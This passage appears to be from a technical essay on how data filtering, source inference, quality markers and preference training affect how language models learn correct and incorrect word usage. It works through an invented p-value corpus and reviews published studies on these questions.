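Training repeatedly on the smallest of the team's own selections beat a single pass over the random sample by 4.89 points. The lead was 5.14 points with models of a billion parameters. It persisted when the team doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, or about seven passes over the filtered text. These runs don't show whether the same holds for much larger models, which need more text and can memorise more of it.

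The model trained on text selected for grammar and style did worse than the one trained on random text. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that rated the pages. The selected documents were also much shorter, at about 300 tokens against 1,150 for the best selection, and were repeated more often in training. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of good grammar, but it shows that a filter described as selecting for grammar can make a model worse.

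Much of the benefit comes from removing bad pages. The coherence filter, which kept 61% of the German documents and ignored whether they were informative, accounts for 2.1 of the 4.9 points. Experiments on English text by Nait Saada and colleagues support this. As they made their filters more selective, their models usually answered more school science questions correctly. But with most reference sets, the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference texts, which should not happen if the filter were simply finding more text like them.

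This is because pages that resemble the ordinary parts of the reference set also resemble the rest of the web, so the formula gives them low scores. The filter therefore keeps pages that resemble the set's most distinctive parts. To test whether this helped, the researchers selected the top 20% of a web corpus with one set of references and treated the result as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly. They then used the new reference set to filter the web again, and a model trained on the top 1% of that selection reached 53.8%. But filters can become too narrow. When the references were web pages about mathematics, scores on the science questions fell at the strictest setting.

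### Better usage or a closer match to the test?

These gains are measured on benchmarks, which are mostly sets of exam-style questions with known answers. A filter could raise the scores by removing nonsense and errors, or by selecting text that reads like the questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests the second possibility. Its method scores web documents by similarity to benchmark examples and trains a classifier to find more similar documents. Across more than 500 models, those trained on the selected text matched those trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered corpus, with less than half the computation, and matched those trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth.

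Selecting text by its similarity to a different set of benchmarks also beat DCLM-Baseline, so the method did more than prepare models for particular questions. However, benchmarks tend to share a register, and a model may benefit simply from reading more text written in the style of an exam.

Filtering can even increase the share of test questions in the corpus. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, hid 35 benchmark samples in a large collection of documents and scored everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the samples so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked test question about 20 times as likely to turn up in training. Gaperon's own classifier had no comparable effect, so developers can avoid the problem if they look for it.

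A model that answers more science questions correctly is more useful, whatever the reason for the improvement. But these questions don't test whether it would use a technical term properly in a letter to a patient, or recognise what a roofer means by "flashing". They also contain little dialect, and Deas and colleagues suspect that this gives developers no incentive to keep any in the corpus.

The German study comes closest to testing usage. After the billion-parameter models were trained to follow instructions, other language models judged 24.0% of the filtered model's answers correct, against 18.0% for the model trained on random text. The answers were free text, so the result is harder to explain by exam style alone, but the judges assessed whole answers and not the use of words. In a direct test, both models would explain the same technical terms in response to formal and casual prompts,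 and specialists would grade the explanations without knowing which model wrote them. None of these studies does that, so the evidence that filtering improves usage is still indirect.

### The p-value corpus after filtering

A filter can make a misuse less common without detecting it. In the invented corpus of 1,000 passages about p-values, suppose a filter that uses formal reference texts keeps 30% of the general web passages and 80% of the statistics texts, whether or not they define the p-value correctly. These rates are also invented.

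| Kind of text | Passages before | Passages kept | Kept with the misuse | Kept and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 700 | 210 | 126 | 84 |
| Statistics texts | 300 | 240 | 24 | 216 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 300 |

Filtering lowers the share of passages with the misuse from 45% to 33%. The drop comes entirely from removing a larger fraction of the web passages than of the statistics texts, since 60% of the remaining web passages and 10% of the remaining statistics texts still contain the misuse. Even if the developer discarded all the web passages, one in ten of the passages left would contain it.

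The filter removed 300 passages with the misuse, but it also removed 250 correct ones, 196 of them from the general web. General web pages held about half of the correct explanations before filtering and only 28% afterwards. Some of the lost passages will have explained the idea in everyday words, which is what a schoolchild asking about p-values needs. The remaining corpus has a higher proportion of correct definitions but fewer plain-English ones.

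A preference for encyclopaedic style could undo most of the gain. Suppose the web pages with the misuse are the more polished ones, and the filter keeps 40% of them but only 15% of the correct web pages. It still keeps 210 web passages, but 168 of them contain the misuse, and the misuse rate in the whole corpus is 43%. The developer would see the same number of documents from the same sources, with no sign of the problem.

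The developer has to filter on how passages define p-values to remove the misuse and keep the plain explanations. A language model could check each passage that mentions p-values for the misuse. This works only for mistakes that someone has listed, and only if the model can distinguish correct usage from incorrect. Prompting it simply to select educational text would probably keep the faulty psychology textbooks.

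## What a model learns when its corpus disagrees

The filtered p-value corpus has 450 passages, and 150 of them still contain the misuse. A model trained on such a corpus mostly learns both usages, each with a probability close to its frequency in similar contexts. It is harder to establish whether the model also learns that one of them is right.

### Frequencies in context

Pretraining raises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what people actually wrote. Suppose many passages are identical up to the point where a definition begins, and a fraction f of them continue with the correct definition. If the model gives that continuation the probability q and the misuse the rest, its average score is

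f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q)

The score is highest when q equals f, which is two thirds in the filtered corpus. Over three passages, two correct and one with the misuse, a model that sets q to 2/3 scores −1.91 in natural logarithms. A model that sets q to 0.9 gains about 0.6 on the two correct passages but loses 1.2 on the misuse, and scores −2.51. Training therefore pushes q back towards two thirds, even though a developer would prefer the more confident model.

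The same reasoning applies separately to every context the model can tell apart. After a formal salutation, "I could" nearly always leads to "have", while in a string of text messages "of" is more likely. Two passages rarely match word for word, so a model has to generalise from text of a similar kind. If x is the text so far, y a possible continuation and s a kind of source, probability theory gives

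p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) p(y | s, x)

The first factor is the probability that the text so far comes from source s, and the second is the probability that this source would continue with y. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) use a version of this formula in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* to describe what a model approximates when nobody labels its training text. The model has no list of sources, but it predicts better if its computation implicitly estimates p(s | x), which is called *source inference*.

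In the p-value corpus, suppose the phrase "test statistic" occurs in 80% of the statistics texts and 10% of the web passages, so it is eight times likelier in a statistics text. (These rates are invented, like the rest of the example.) A prompt with no clue about its source leaves the model with the proportions of the corpus, 240 statistics texts to 210 web passages. If the prompt contains "test statistic", the relevant passages are 192 statistics texts and 21 web passages, so the probability of a statistics text rises to 192/213, or about 90%. The misuse then has a probability of

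0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 60% ≈ 15%

A cue can also point the other way, as slang might.

| Cue in the prompt | Probability of a statistics text | Probability of the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 33% |
| Eight times likelier in statistics texts | 90% | 15% |
| Eight times likelier in general web text | 13% | 54% |

If the program always picks the most probable option, it gives the correct definition every time for the formal prompt and the misuse every time for the slangy one. People who ask casually are probably also less able to spot the mistake. No cue about the source can bring the rate of misuse below the 10% found in statistics texts.

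Programmers run into the same problem. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, note that a model prompted with low-quality code is likely to continue with more of it, even when the user wants good code. The low-quality continuation is a correct prediction of the rest of the file.

### Do models go beyond frequency?

A model might still favour correct answers more than their frequency in the corpus would predict. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct derivation and once with an error. The errors were random in one version of the corpus,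 while in another all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference for correct solutions by giving it one correct and one incorrect solution and checking which it assigns the higher probability. Krestnikov shows that a model with no preference can pass this test. Suppose half the solutions in the corpus are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, and the model can't predict which error will appear. If it matches these frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is more probable in every comparison, although the wrong solutions have a combined probability of 0.5.

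Krestnikov therefore listed every error that the generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the error can take. For the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, the size of the preference depended heavily on the measure used.

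| Measure, with random errors | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs in which the correct solution was more probable per token | 87.4% |
| Correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus | 77.6% |
| Correct solution's share against every possible error | 59.0% |

The model exceeded what frequency alone would predict by nine points, less than the 28 and 37 points suggested by the two comparisons with a single error. A second corpus, from a different generator, gave 59.4% at the same size.

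Smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus. Their shares were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%, in order of size, although they ranked the correct solution first in 72% to 89% of pairs. Those shares are probably too low and could hide a slight preference, because small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, the smallest model gave only 64.1% to the correct solutions, while the largest gave 99.7%.

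When the errors followed a single false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappeared at every size. Their share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and between 46.7% and 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Each problem has only one wrong solution in this condition, so the pairwise test cannot inflate their share.

### Why consistent errors survive

A model can learn a consistent error as a rule and apply it to problems it has never seen. It can't do this with random errors, because the problem doesn't determine which error appears. Krestnikov tested this by varying how errors in the corpus were chosen while scoring the models against the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers. In one condition, the generator changed the product of two numbers by one of ten offsets, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model can learn this pattern.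 In another condition, the choice of error depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem. This rule was just as deterministic, but no model learned it.

At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the errors were random, 54.8% when they followed the pattern that no model learned, and 43.4% when they followed the learnable one. The contrast between random and learnable errors persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Errors that followed a rule therefore did more damage than random ones only when the model could learn the rule.

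Despite the low share, the correct solution held 65.1% against the particular error that the pattern selected, so the models had not come to favour the wrong answer. Krestnikov could not determine whether the learnable pattern drew probability towards the false system or only lowered the models' confidence in the correct one.

The study's title refers to a possible reason for the preference. A learner that stores its data as compactly as possible can record correct mathematics as a few rules but has to record thousands of unrelated errors one by one. A single false rule would take as little space as the true one, which would explain why the models didn't reject it. Krestnikov built two experiments to confirm this and now counts both as failures. In one, he increased the number of false rules from one to two, and the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but the share against all possible errors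 stayed at 48%. In the other, he made a single false rule take more space to store, and again only the measure that ignored the other possible errors rose. He still cites compression as a motivation for the work but doesn't claim to have measured it.

The finding about consistent errors also has an exception. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct, the largest model gave the correct solution a higher probability 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The finding did carry over to ordinary prose. When he replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, such as "Japan" for every "France", the models gave the true version a higher probability in slightly under half of the pairs. All the models are small, most of the evidence comes from formal mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial systems.

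Scattered errors are even less likely to appear when the model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose that, after a casual prompt, wrong definitions of the p-value have a total probability of 54%, as in the table above. If they are all the same mistake, the model gives that mistake. If they are split equally among six mistakes, each has only 9%, so the model gives the correct definition, which has 46%. Krestnikov's largest models followed this pattern when they wrote solutions themselves. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule.

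Misconceptions tend to repeat more consistently than typing errors do. Most of the faulty psychology textbooks gave the same wrong explanation of statistical significance, so a model trained on them would easily predict the error. The frequency of an error also matters. When false solutions that followed one rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, Krestnikov's models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 90% of pairs.

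A rare error can also have no competing usage in the corpus. No laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists, though the phrase sounds like one. In November 2022 a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase on PubPeer, a forum for comments on scientific papers, and the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several more articles. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Magazinov suspects it came from a digitised 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" was in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and faulty processing could have joined them.

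Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to a glitch in AI training data and call it a "digital fossil". Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase, and suggests that freely available training data could be why. The faulty scan is still a conjecture, and outsiders can't confirm how the phrase reached each model because many developers won't describe their training data in detail. Information for Practice's extract from *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* says that deleting every page with the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

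The formula explains why such a rare error can survive. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a tiny fraction of all writing about microscopes, but almost every passage in the corpus that contains "vegetative electron" continues with "microscopy". Source inference doesn't prevent the error either, because the phrase occurs in scientific papers, and a filter that favours formal writing would keep those papers.

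### Signs that models infer the source

The formula describes what a good predictor should do, not necessarily what real models do. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that real models do work this way, and that this is how they can separate true statements from false ones without labels. Reliable writers on different subjects share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a truthful *persona*, infer from the prompt whether it is continuing that persona's text, and answer accordingly.

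The researchers gave a chat model named Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, on the numbers Alpaca computes internally while reading each question. The probe could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before Alpaca began writing it. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

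Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. Truthful answers, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered them to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement, so practice at answering questions did not cause the gain. Because the model could not have learned the test answers from the training questions, they conclude that training changed which persona it adopted. The model may also have learned to say "no" more often, which is often the right answer because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still clearly lowered them.

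To find out where such a persona could come from, the researchers trained small models on arithmetic by invented authors, each of whom used either the true or the false meaning of each symbol. When some authors were truthful about nearly everything, the model predicted that a new author with a truthful record would also use the true meaning of an unfamiliar symbol. When each author was right about a different set of symbols, the training data still included every correct meaning, but nothing in the data linked them to one another, and the model treated even the most truthful new author as unreliable.

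The arithmetic model also computed both the true and the false answer, and probes could recover both from its internal numbers whichever author it was imitating. If large models work the same way, later training may only need to change which answer they select, which would explain why a small number of examples had such a broad effect on Alpaca. But this experiment named each author explicitly, while a large model has to infer the author from the writing.

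A later experiment indicates that style can't be the whole explanation. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on pairs of statements with no style at all. In each pair, either both statements were correct or both ended in a random word. A model that detects that the first statement is false can therefore assign less probability to the usual answer for the second. The benefit depends on how mixed the text is. It is one bit of information per pair if half of the pairs are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

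The models first memorised the facts, and later learned to tell true pairs from false ones by comparing the word in the text with the word they had memorised. When the two words matched, their signals largely cancelled out inside the model, and a later step turned the smaller remaining signal into a more confident prediction.

In this experiment, "true" means the most frequent ending for each subject, because that is the one the model memorises. If most definitions of the p-value in a corpus were wrong, the same mechanism would mark the correct definition as suspicious.

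The advantage also depends on false statements occurring together in real text. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event descriptions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence that mistakes cluster, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and a rumoured event that an article correctly denies is also labelled false.

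### Learning which sources to trust

Source inference affects how a model uses what it has learned, and the source may also affect how much the model learns from a document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. The first was statements of whom an alias referred to, such as that "xyz" was Cleopatra. The second was questions with answers, such as what xyz did. Each statement began with one of two meaningless strings. Statements that began with one string always agreed with the answers, and those that began with the other always contradicted them.

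The researchers then trained the model on accurate statements about new aliases, without any questions. Half the statements followed the reliable string and half followed the other. When the researchers asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the statement had followed the reliable string, even though nothing in the second round of training rewarded this. The model had come to absorb more from one source than from another, which the researchers call *implicit meta-learning*.

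The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, but it appeared only when the person's name came last in the statement. Larger training batches weakened it. The researchers suspect that the first round of training had aligned the two kinds of text, so that learning a statement after the reliable string also improved the related answers. They found signs of this in the model's weight updates, but no conclusive explanation.

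When statements followed a third string that the model had never seen, the model absorbed them better than statements that followed the reliable string, at least on the direct questions. This result doesn't fit, because a string with a reliable record should have helped more than one with no record. The texts were also far simpler than a web corpus, and nobody has shown the effect in ordinary pretraining.

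Even if it does occur there, a source counts as "reliable" when it helps predict other training text. A website that repeats the common misuse of the p-value helps a model predict other sites that misuse it the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues themselves warn that widespread misunderstandings could look consistent enough for a model to treat them as reliable.

Explicit warnings do not reliably stop a model from learning false claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models absorb implanted facts, trained models on false documents that began with a notice that they were false. The models could identify the documents as false when asked, yet training still made them more likely to treat the content as true. The notice substantially weakened this effect only for egregious claims. Models instructed during training to pretend that the claims were true did not treat them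 as true once the instruction was removed. The misuse of the p-value is plausible, so a note that it is a mistake may not stop a model from learning it.

### Naming the source

A developer can name a document's source in the training text instead of leaving the model to infer it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens. The same model trained without domains averaged 55.7% after as many tokens, and needed 240 billion to catch up. The last phase was necessary, because a model that saw domains throughout pretraining averaged only 50.3% when tested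 without them.

The domains also let users change the model's answers. The researchers put a web address in front of questions that test common sense, with no worked examples. The model answered 60.9% correctly after the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The weights and questions were the same each time, so this is direct evidence that a model's accuracy can depend on which source it is continuing. An invented address with a suitable name also helped.

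When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random code, the model scored 56.7%, the same as with the real names. The improvement evidently came from marking which documents belonged together, and no one had to label which groups were good. The researchers ran each experiment once, on English text only, and did not examine what happens to the effect in post-training.

Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source of unlabeled text. Higuchi and colleagues trained small models on strings from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five binary choices. Half of the training strings began with labels that revealed some or all of those choices. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled string and checked how often it completed the string grammatically.

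| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models that had seen three labels did slightly better than those that had seen none when the prompt was long, but almost always failed when it was only five tokens. Labels make it easier to learn how text from each source continues, which is the second factor in the formula, but they give the model less practice at estimating the first factor. Average prediction loss was the same for all the models, so a developer who tracked only that loss would have missed the problem.

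Gao and colleagues' main tests put five worked examples before each question, and that much context may be why they did not see this failure. Real text also contains more clues per word than an artificial grammar, so the failure may be much milder in practice. But some prompts are as short as "What's a p-value?", so a developer who trains with source labels should test the model on questions of that length.

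### Marking good and bad text

Developers can also label the quality of a text instead of its origin. Korbak and colleagues had an automatic scorer rate every sentence or line of a corpus and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict each kind of text after its marker, and the researchers then used the "good" marker to start the text they wanted it to generate. This kept bad text in the corpus, where the model could learn from it without imitating it later.

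They tested this on offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and compliance with PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python. The average offensiveness score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with marking. On general language tests, the models did about as well as ordinary ones. Discarding the bad documents also worked well and produced the best compliance with PEP 8, but in two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. On tests of whether code worked, discarding the bad files did as well as marking them or better.

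Marking text from the beginning of training also worked better than correcting the model later. On personal information, a model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013 at the end, against 0.0018 for one trained with them only in the second half. A model trained with markers only late did as badly after one round of hostile prompts as the other did after ten, but every model kept getting worse as the attacks continued.

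These models had only 124 million parameters, and none of the tasks concerned the meaning of words. The PEP 8 task comes closest to a norm of correct use, but a program can check that norm exactly. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that got good results on offensive language by marking only a fraction of the corpus, so less text would need scoring.

For the p-value, marking could replace the quality filter. Suppose a checker reads all 1,000 passages in the original corpus, catches 80% of the 450 misuses and never flags a correct passage. It marks 640 passages as good, and 90 of those contain the misuse. A model that starts from that marker would misuse the term 14% of the time, compared with 33% after filtering, and it wouldn't need a formal prompt to reach that lower rate. All 280 correct explanations from the general web would remain, including those in everyday words.

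The misuses the checker overlooks will probably be subtle, and the model will learn them as examples of good text. A checker that shares the misconception behind a misuse will mark it as good and may flag the correct definition.

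## Collecting preferences and training on them

A base model trained on the filtered p-value corpus misuses the term 33% of the time. Suppose the developer asks people to compare the model's answers and trains it on their choices. Nobody has to write a definition or mark a passage as wrong, but the raters may slightly favour the misuse, and training can turn that preference into the model's usual answer.

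### From choices to scores

To collect preference data, the developer takes prompts like those users will send and has the model write two or more answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A rater, often another model, then compares them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, describes two open preference collections rated by models of GPT-4's class and two rated by people.

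The raters' choices only compare answers within a pair. To score any answer on its own, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry formula*:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the reward, or score, that the reward model gives to answer y. How often raters choose each answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, they choose each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

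Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. This resembles pretraining, except that the model predicts the raters' choice instead of the next token. If 55 of 100 raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(55/45), or about 0.20.

The same gap can come from 100 raters who are all nearly indifferent, or from 55 who firmly want simple wording and 45 who firmly want precision. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each example in a set of answers to open-ended questions. Reward models matched people's ratings less well when individual tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar quality overall.

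### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Goodhart's law applies to reward models too, so developers do not train a model only to maximise the reward. They subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model and maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the start of this stage. KL, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π assigns more probability to answers that the copy rarely gives. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

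The ideal solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each product must be divided by the total of all the products to make the probabilities add up to 1. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) describe the result as an exponential tilt of the starting model and credit it to a 2022 paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley.

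With only two possible answers, the result takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the starting model's probability for the first answer and q the trained model's. The quantity to maximise is

q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ − β [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. This gives

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

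Training multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the reward gap. This has the same form as the virtual evidence in Demski's essay, where a rater's mark multiplies the odds that a usage is acceptable. The raters determine the gap, and the developer sets how heavily it counts by choosing β.

Direct preference optimization rearranges the same solution to express the reward as β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can therefore fit π to the raters' choices directly.

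### A 55% majority for the misuse

Suppose raters compare a correct definition of the p-value with the common misuse. Both are fluent, but 55 of 100 raters prefer the misuse because it reads more simply. (The figures are again invented.) The reward gap is 0.20. At β = 0.1, the odds of the misuse rise by a factor of exp(2.0), or about 7.4, from 1:2 to 3.7:1. The rate of misuse therefore rises from 33% to about 79%.

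| β | Odds multiplied by | Misuse after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 97% |

The raters' preference multiplies the odds of the misuse by 55/45 only when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the factor is 55/45 raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent pieces of evidence had each favoured the misuse by 55 to 45. The raters may share a single misconception, so Demski's worry about raters who take their objections from one old style guide applies here too.

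By the same arithmetic, if 55 of 100 raters prefer the correct definition, as might happen with a panel of statisticians, the model's rate of misuse falls from 33% to 6%. If the program always picks the most probable answer, a 55% majority for the misuse changes the model from always right to always wrong.

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, but real reward models do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated stylistic biases, such as a bias toward longer responses, and found that preference models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. If a reward model overestimated the appeal of simple wording and doubled the gap to 0.40, the misuse would reach 96%. If it underestimated that appeal, it could cancel the raters' preference entirely.

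It also assumes full optimisation, but developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and a model stopped partway might misuse the term between 33% and 79% of the time. Optimising against a reward model for too long can also lower the quality it is supposed to measure, as happened in earlier research that Zamaraeva and colleagues cite. Real answers can be worded in thousands of ways. Changing the weights for one prompt also affects answers to others, so a model rewarded for a simple definition of the p-value may simplify its definition of a confidence interval as well.

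### Do raters like the words that models overuse?

Researchers can look for slight preferences in real models by studying word choice. Chat models are notorious for *lexical overuse*, which means using some words, such as "delve", far more often than comparable human text does. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on a related habit of phrasing, an early study by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, the raw corpus or the method of picking words was responsible, but left open whether human feedback was. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates that possibility.

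They began with 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, all published in 2020, before chat models were common. They gave the first half of each abstract to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters each, and asked for a continuation. One version was the base model. The other, Instruct, had gone through Meta's post-training, which included direct preference optimization. Each version produced more than two million words. These words rose most, along with "underscore", which came sixth:

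| Word | Base (per million words) | Instruct (per million words) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| nuance (tagged as a verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 6,302% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because a rate of 0.6 per million in a corpus of this size is only one or two occurrences. Some increases also do not reflect taste. "Radar" rose by about 2,590% because several abstracts discussed radar and only the Instruct model's text stayed on that subject. But of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list also included 28 of 32 words that other researchers had identified as overused.

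Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They removed versions of the wrong length and any that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "realm", because participants might already dislike those words. They scored each remaining version by adding up how much its words had risen between the base model and Instruct. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

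They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. Each participant compared up to 20 of these pairs, mixed with attention and language checks. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the version rich in the overused words 52.4% of the time.

### How strong is the causal claim?

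Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, with a p-value below 0.01. That test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people and covered only 30 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gave the same estimate, 0.524, with a test statistic of 33.2. But that statistic compares the estimate with zero instead of 0.5, the share expected if participants had no preference. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts 0.524 only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, so the evidence for any overall preference is weaker than the study suggests.

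The researchers excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing the attention checks. This should not have created a preference, because the checks had nothing to do with the overused words and the researchers randomised which version appeared on the left. But the remaining participants may be more careful than the commercial raters who train models. If those raters skim as much as the people who failed the checks, random clicking would push the preference in their ratings closer to 50%.

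The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also goes against the explanation. When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suspect that the word stood out. Meta's raters may have reacted differently, but this experiment gives no reason to think they liked "nuanced".

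The comparison of the two Llama versions cannot isolate the effect of preference training either, because Instruct had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, safety training and training to use tools. Juzek and Ward reply that none of these is known to cause overuse, but later evidence from another model family suggests that supervised fine-tuning can. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3.1 to "Pick a word". The base version never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. The word appeared after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 7% of answers after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning.

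The study also did not train a model on the participants' choices. By the formula, a split of 52.4 to 47.6 is a reward gap of about 0.10, which would multiply the odds by 2.6 at β = 0.1. That would be noticeable, but much smaller than the increase for "nuanced", which became about 84 times as frequent. Even if a single word were responsible for the whole preference, β would have to be about 0.02 to produce such an increase. Preference training may well contribute to lexical overuse, as Juzek and Ward conclude, but their results do not establish it as the main cause, and they tested only one family of models.

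### Why readers dislike what raters choose

Raters may like these words even though many readers complain about them. Juzek and Ward suggest that the two groups differ, since raters tend to be young and live in the Global South, while most of the published criticism comes from the Global North. Or the task may explain the difference, if raters who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

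Zamaraeva and colleagues propose a third, based on how often a phrase recurs. They studied "rather than", which appears about seven times as often in recent computational linguistics papers as in papers from 2019. Raters in open preference data favoured answers with the construction, and open reward models scored those answers higher. The researchers conjecture that a rater who sees it once gives the answer credit for precision, whereas someone reading a whole paper sees it repeatedly. A comparison of two answers can't measure the effect of that repetition. The same would hold for a word like "nuanced", which becomes tiresome only when it recurs across many abstracts. The ideal solution has the same limitation, because r(x, y) scores each answer separately and doesn't depend on what the model wrote for other users.

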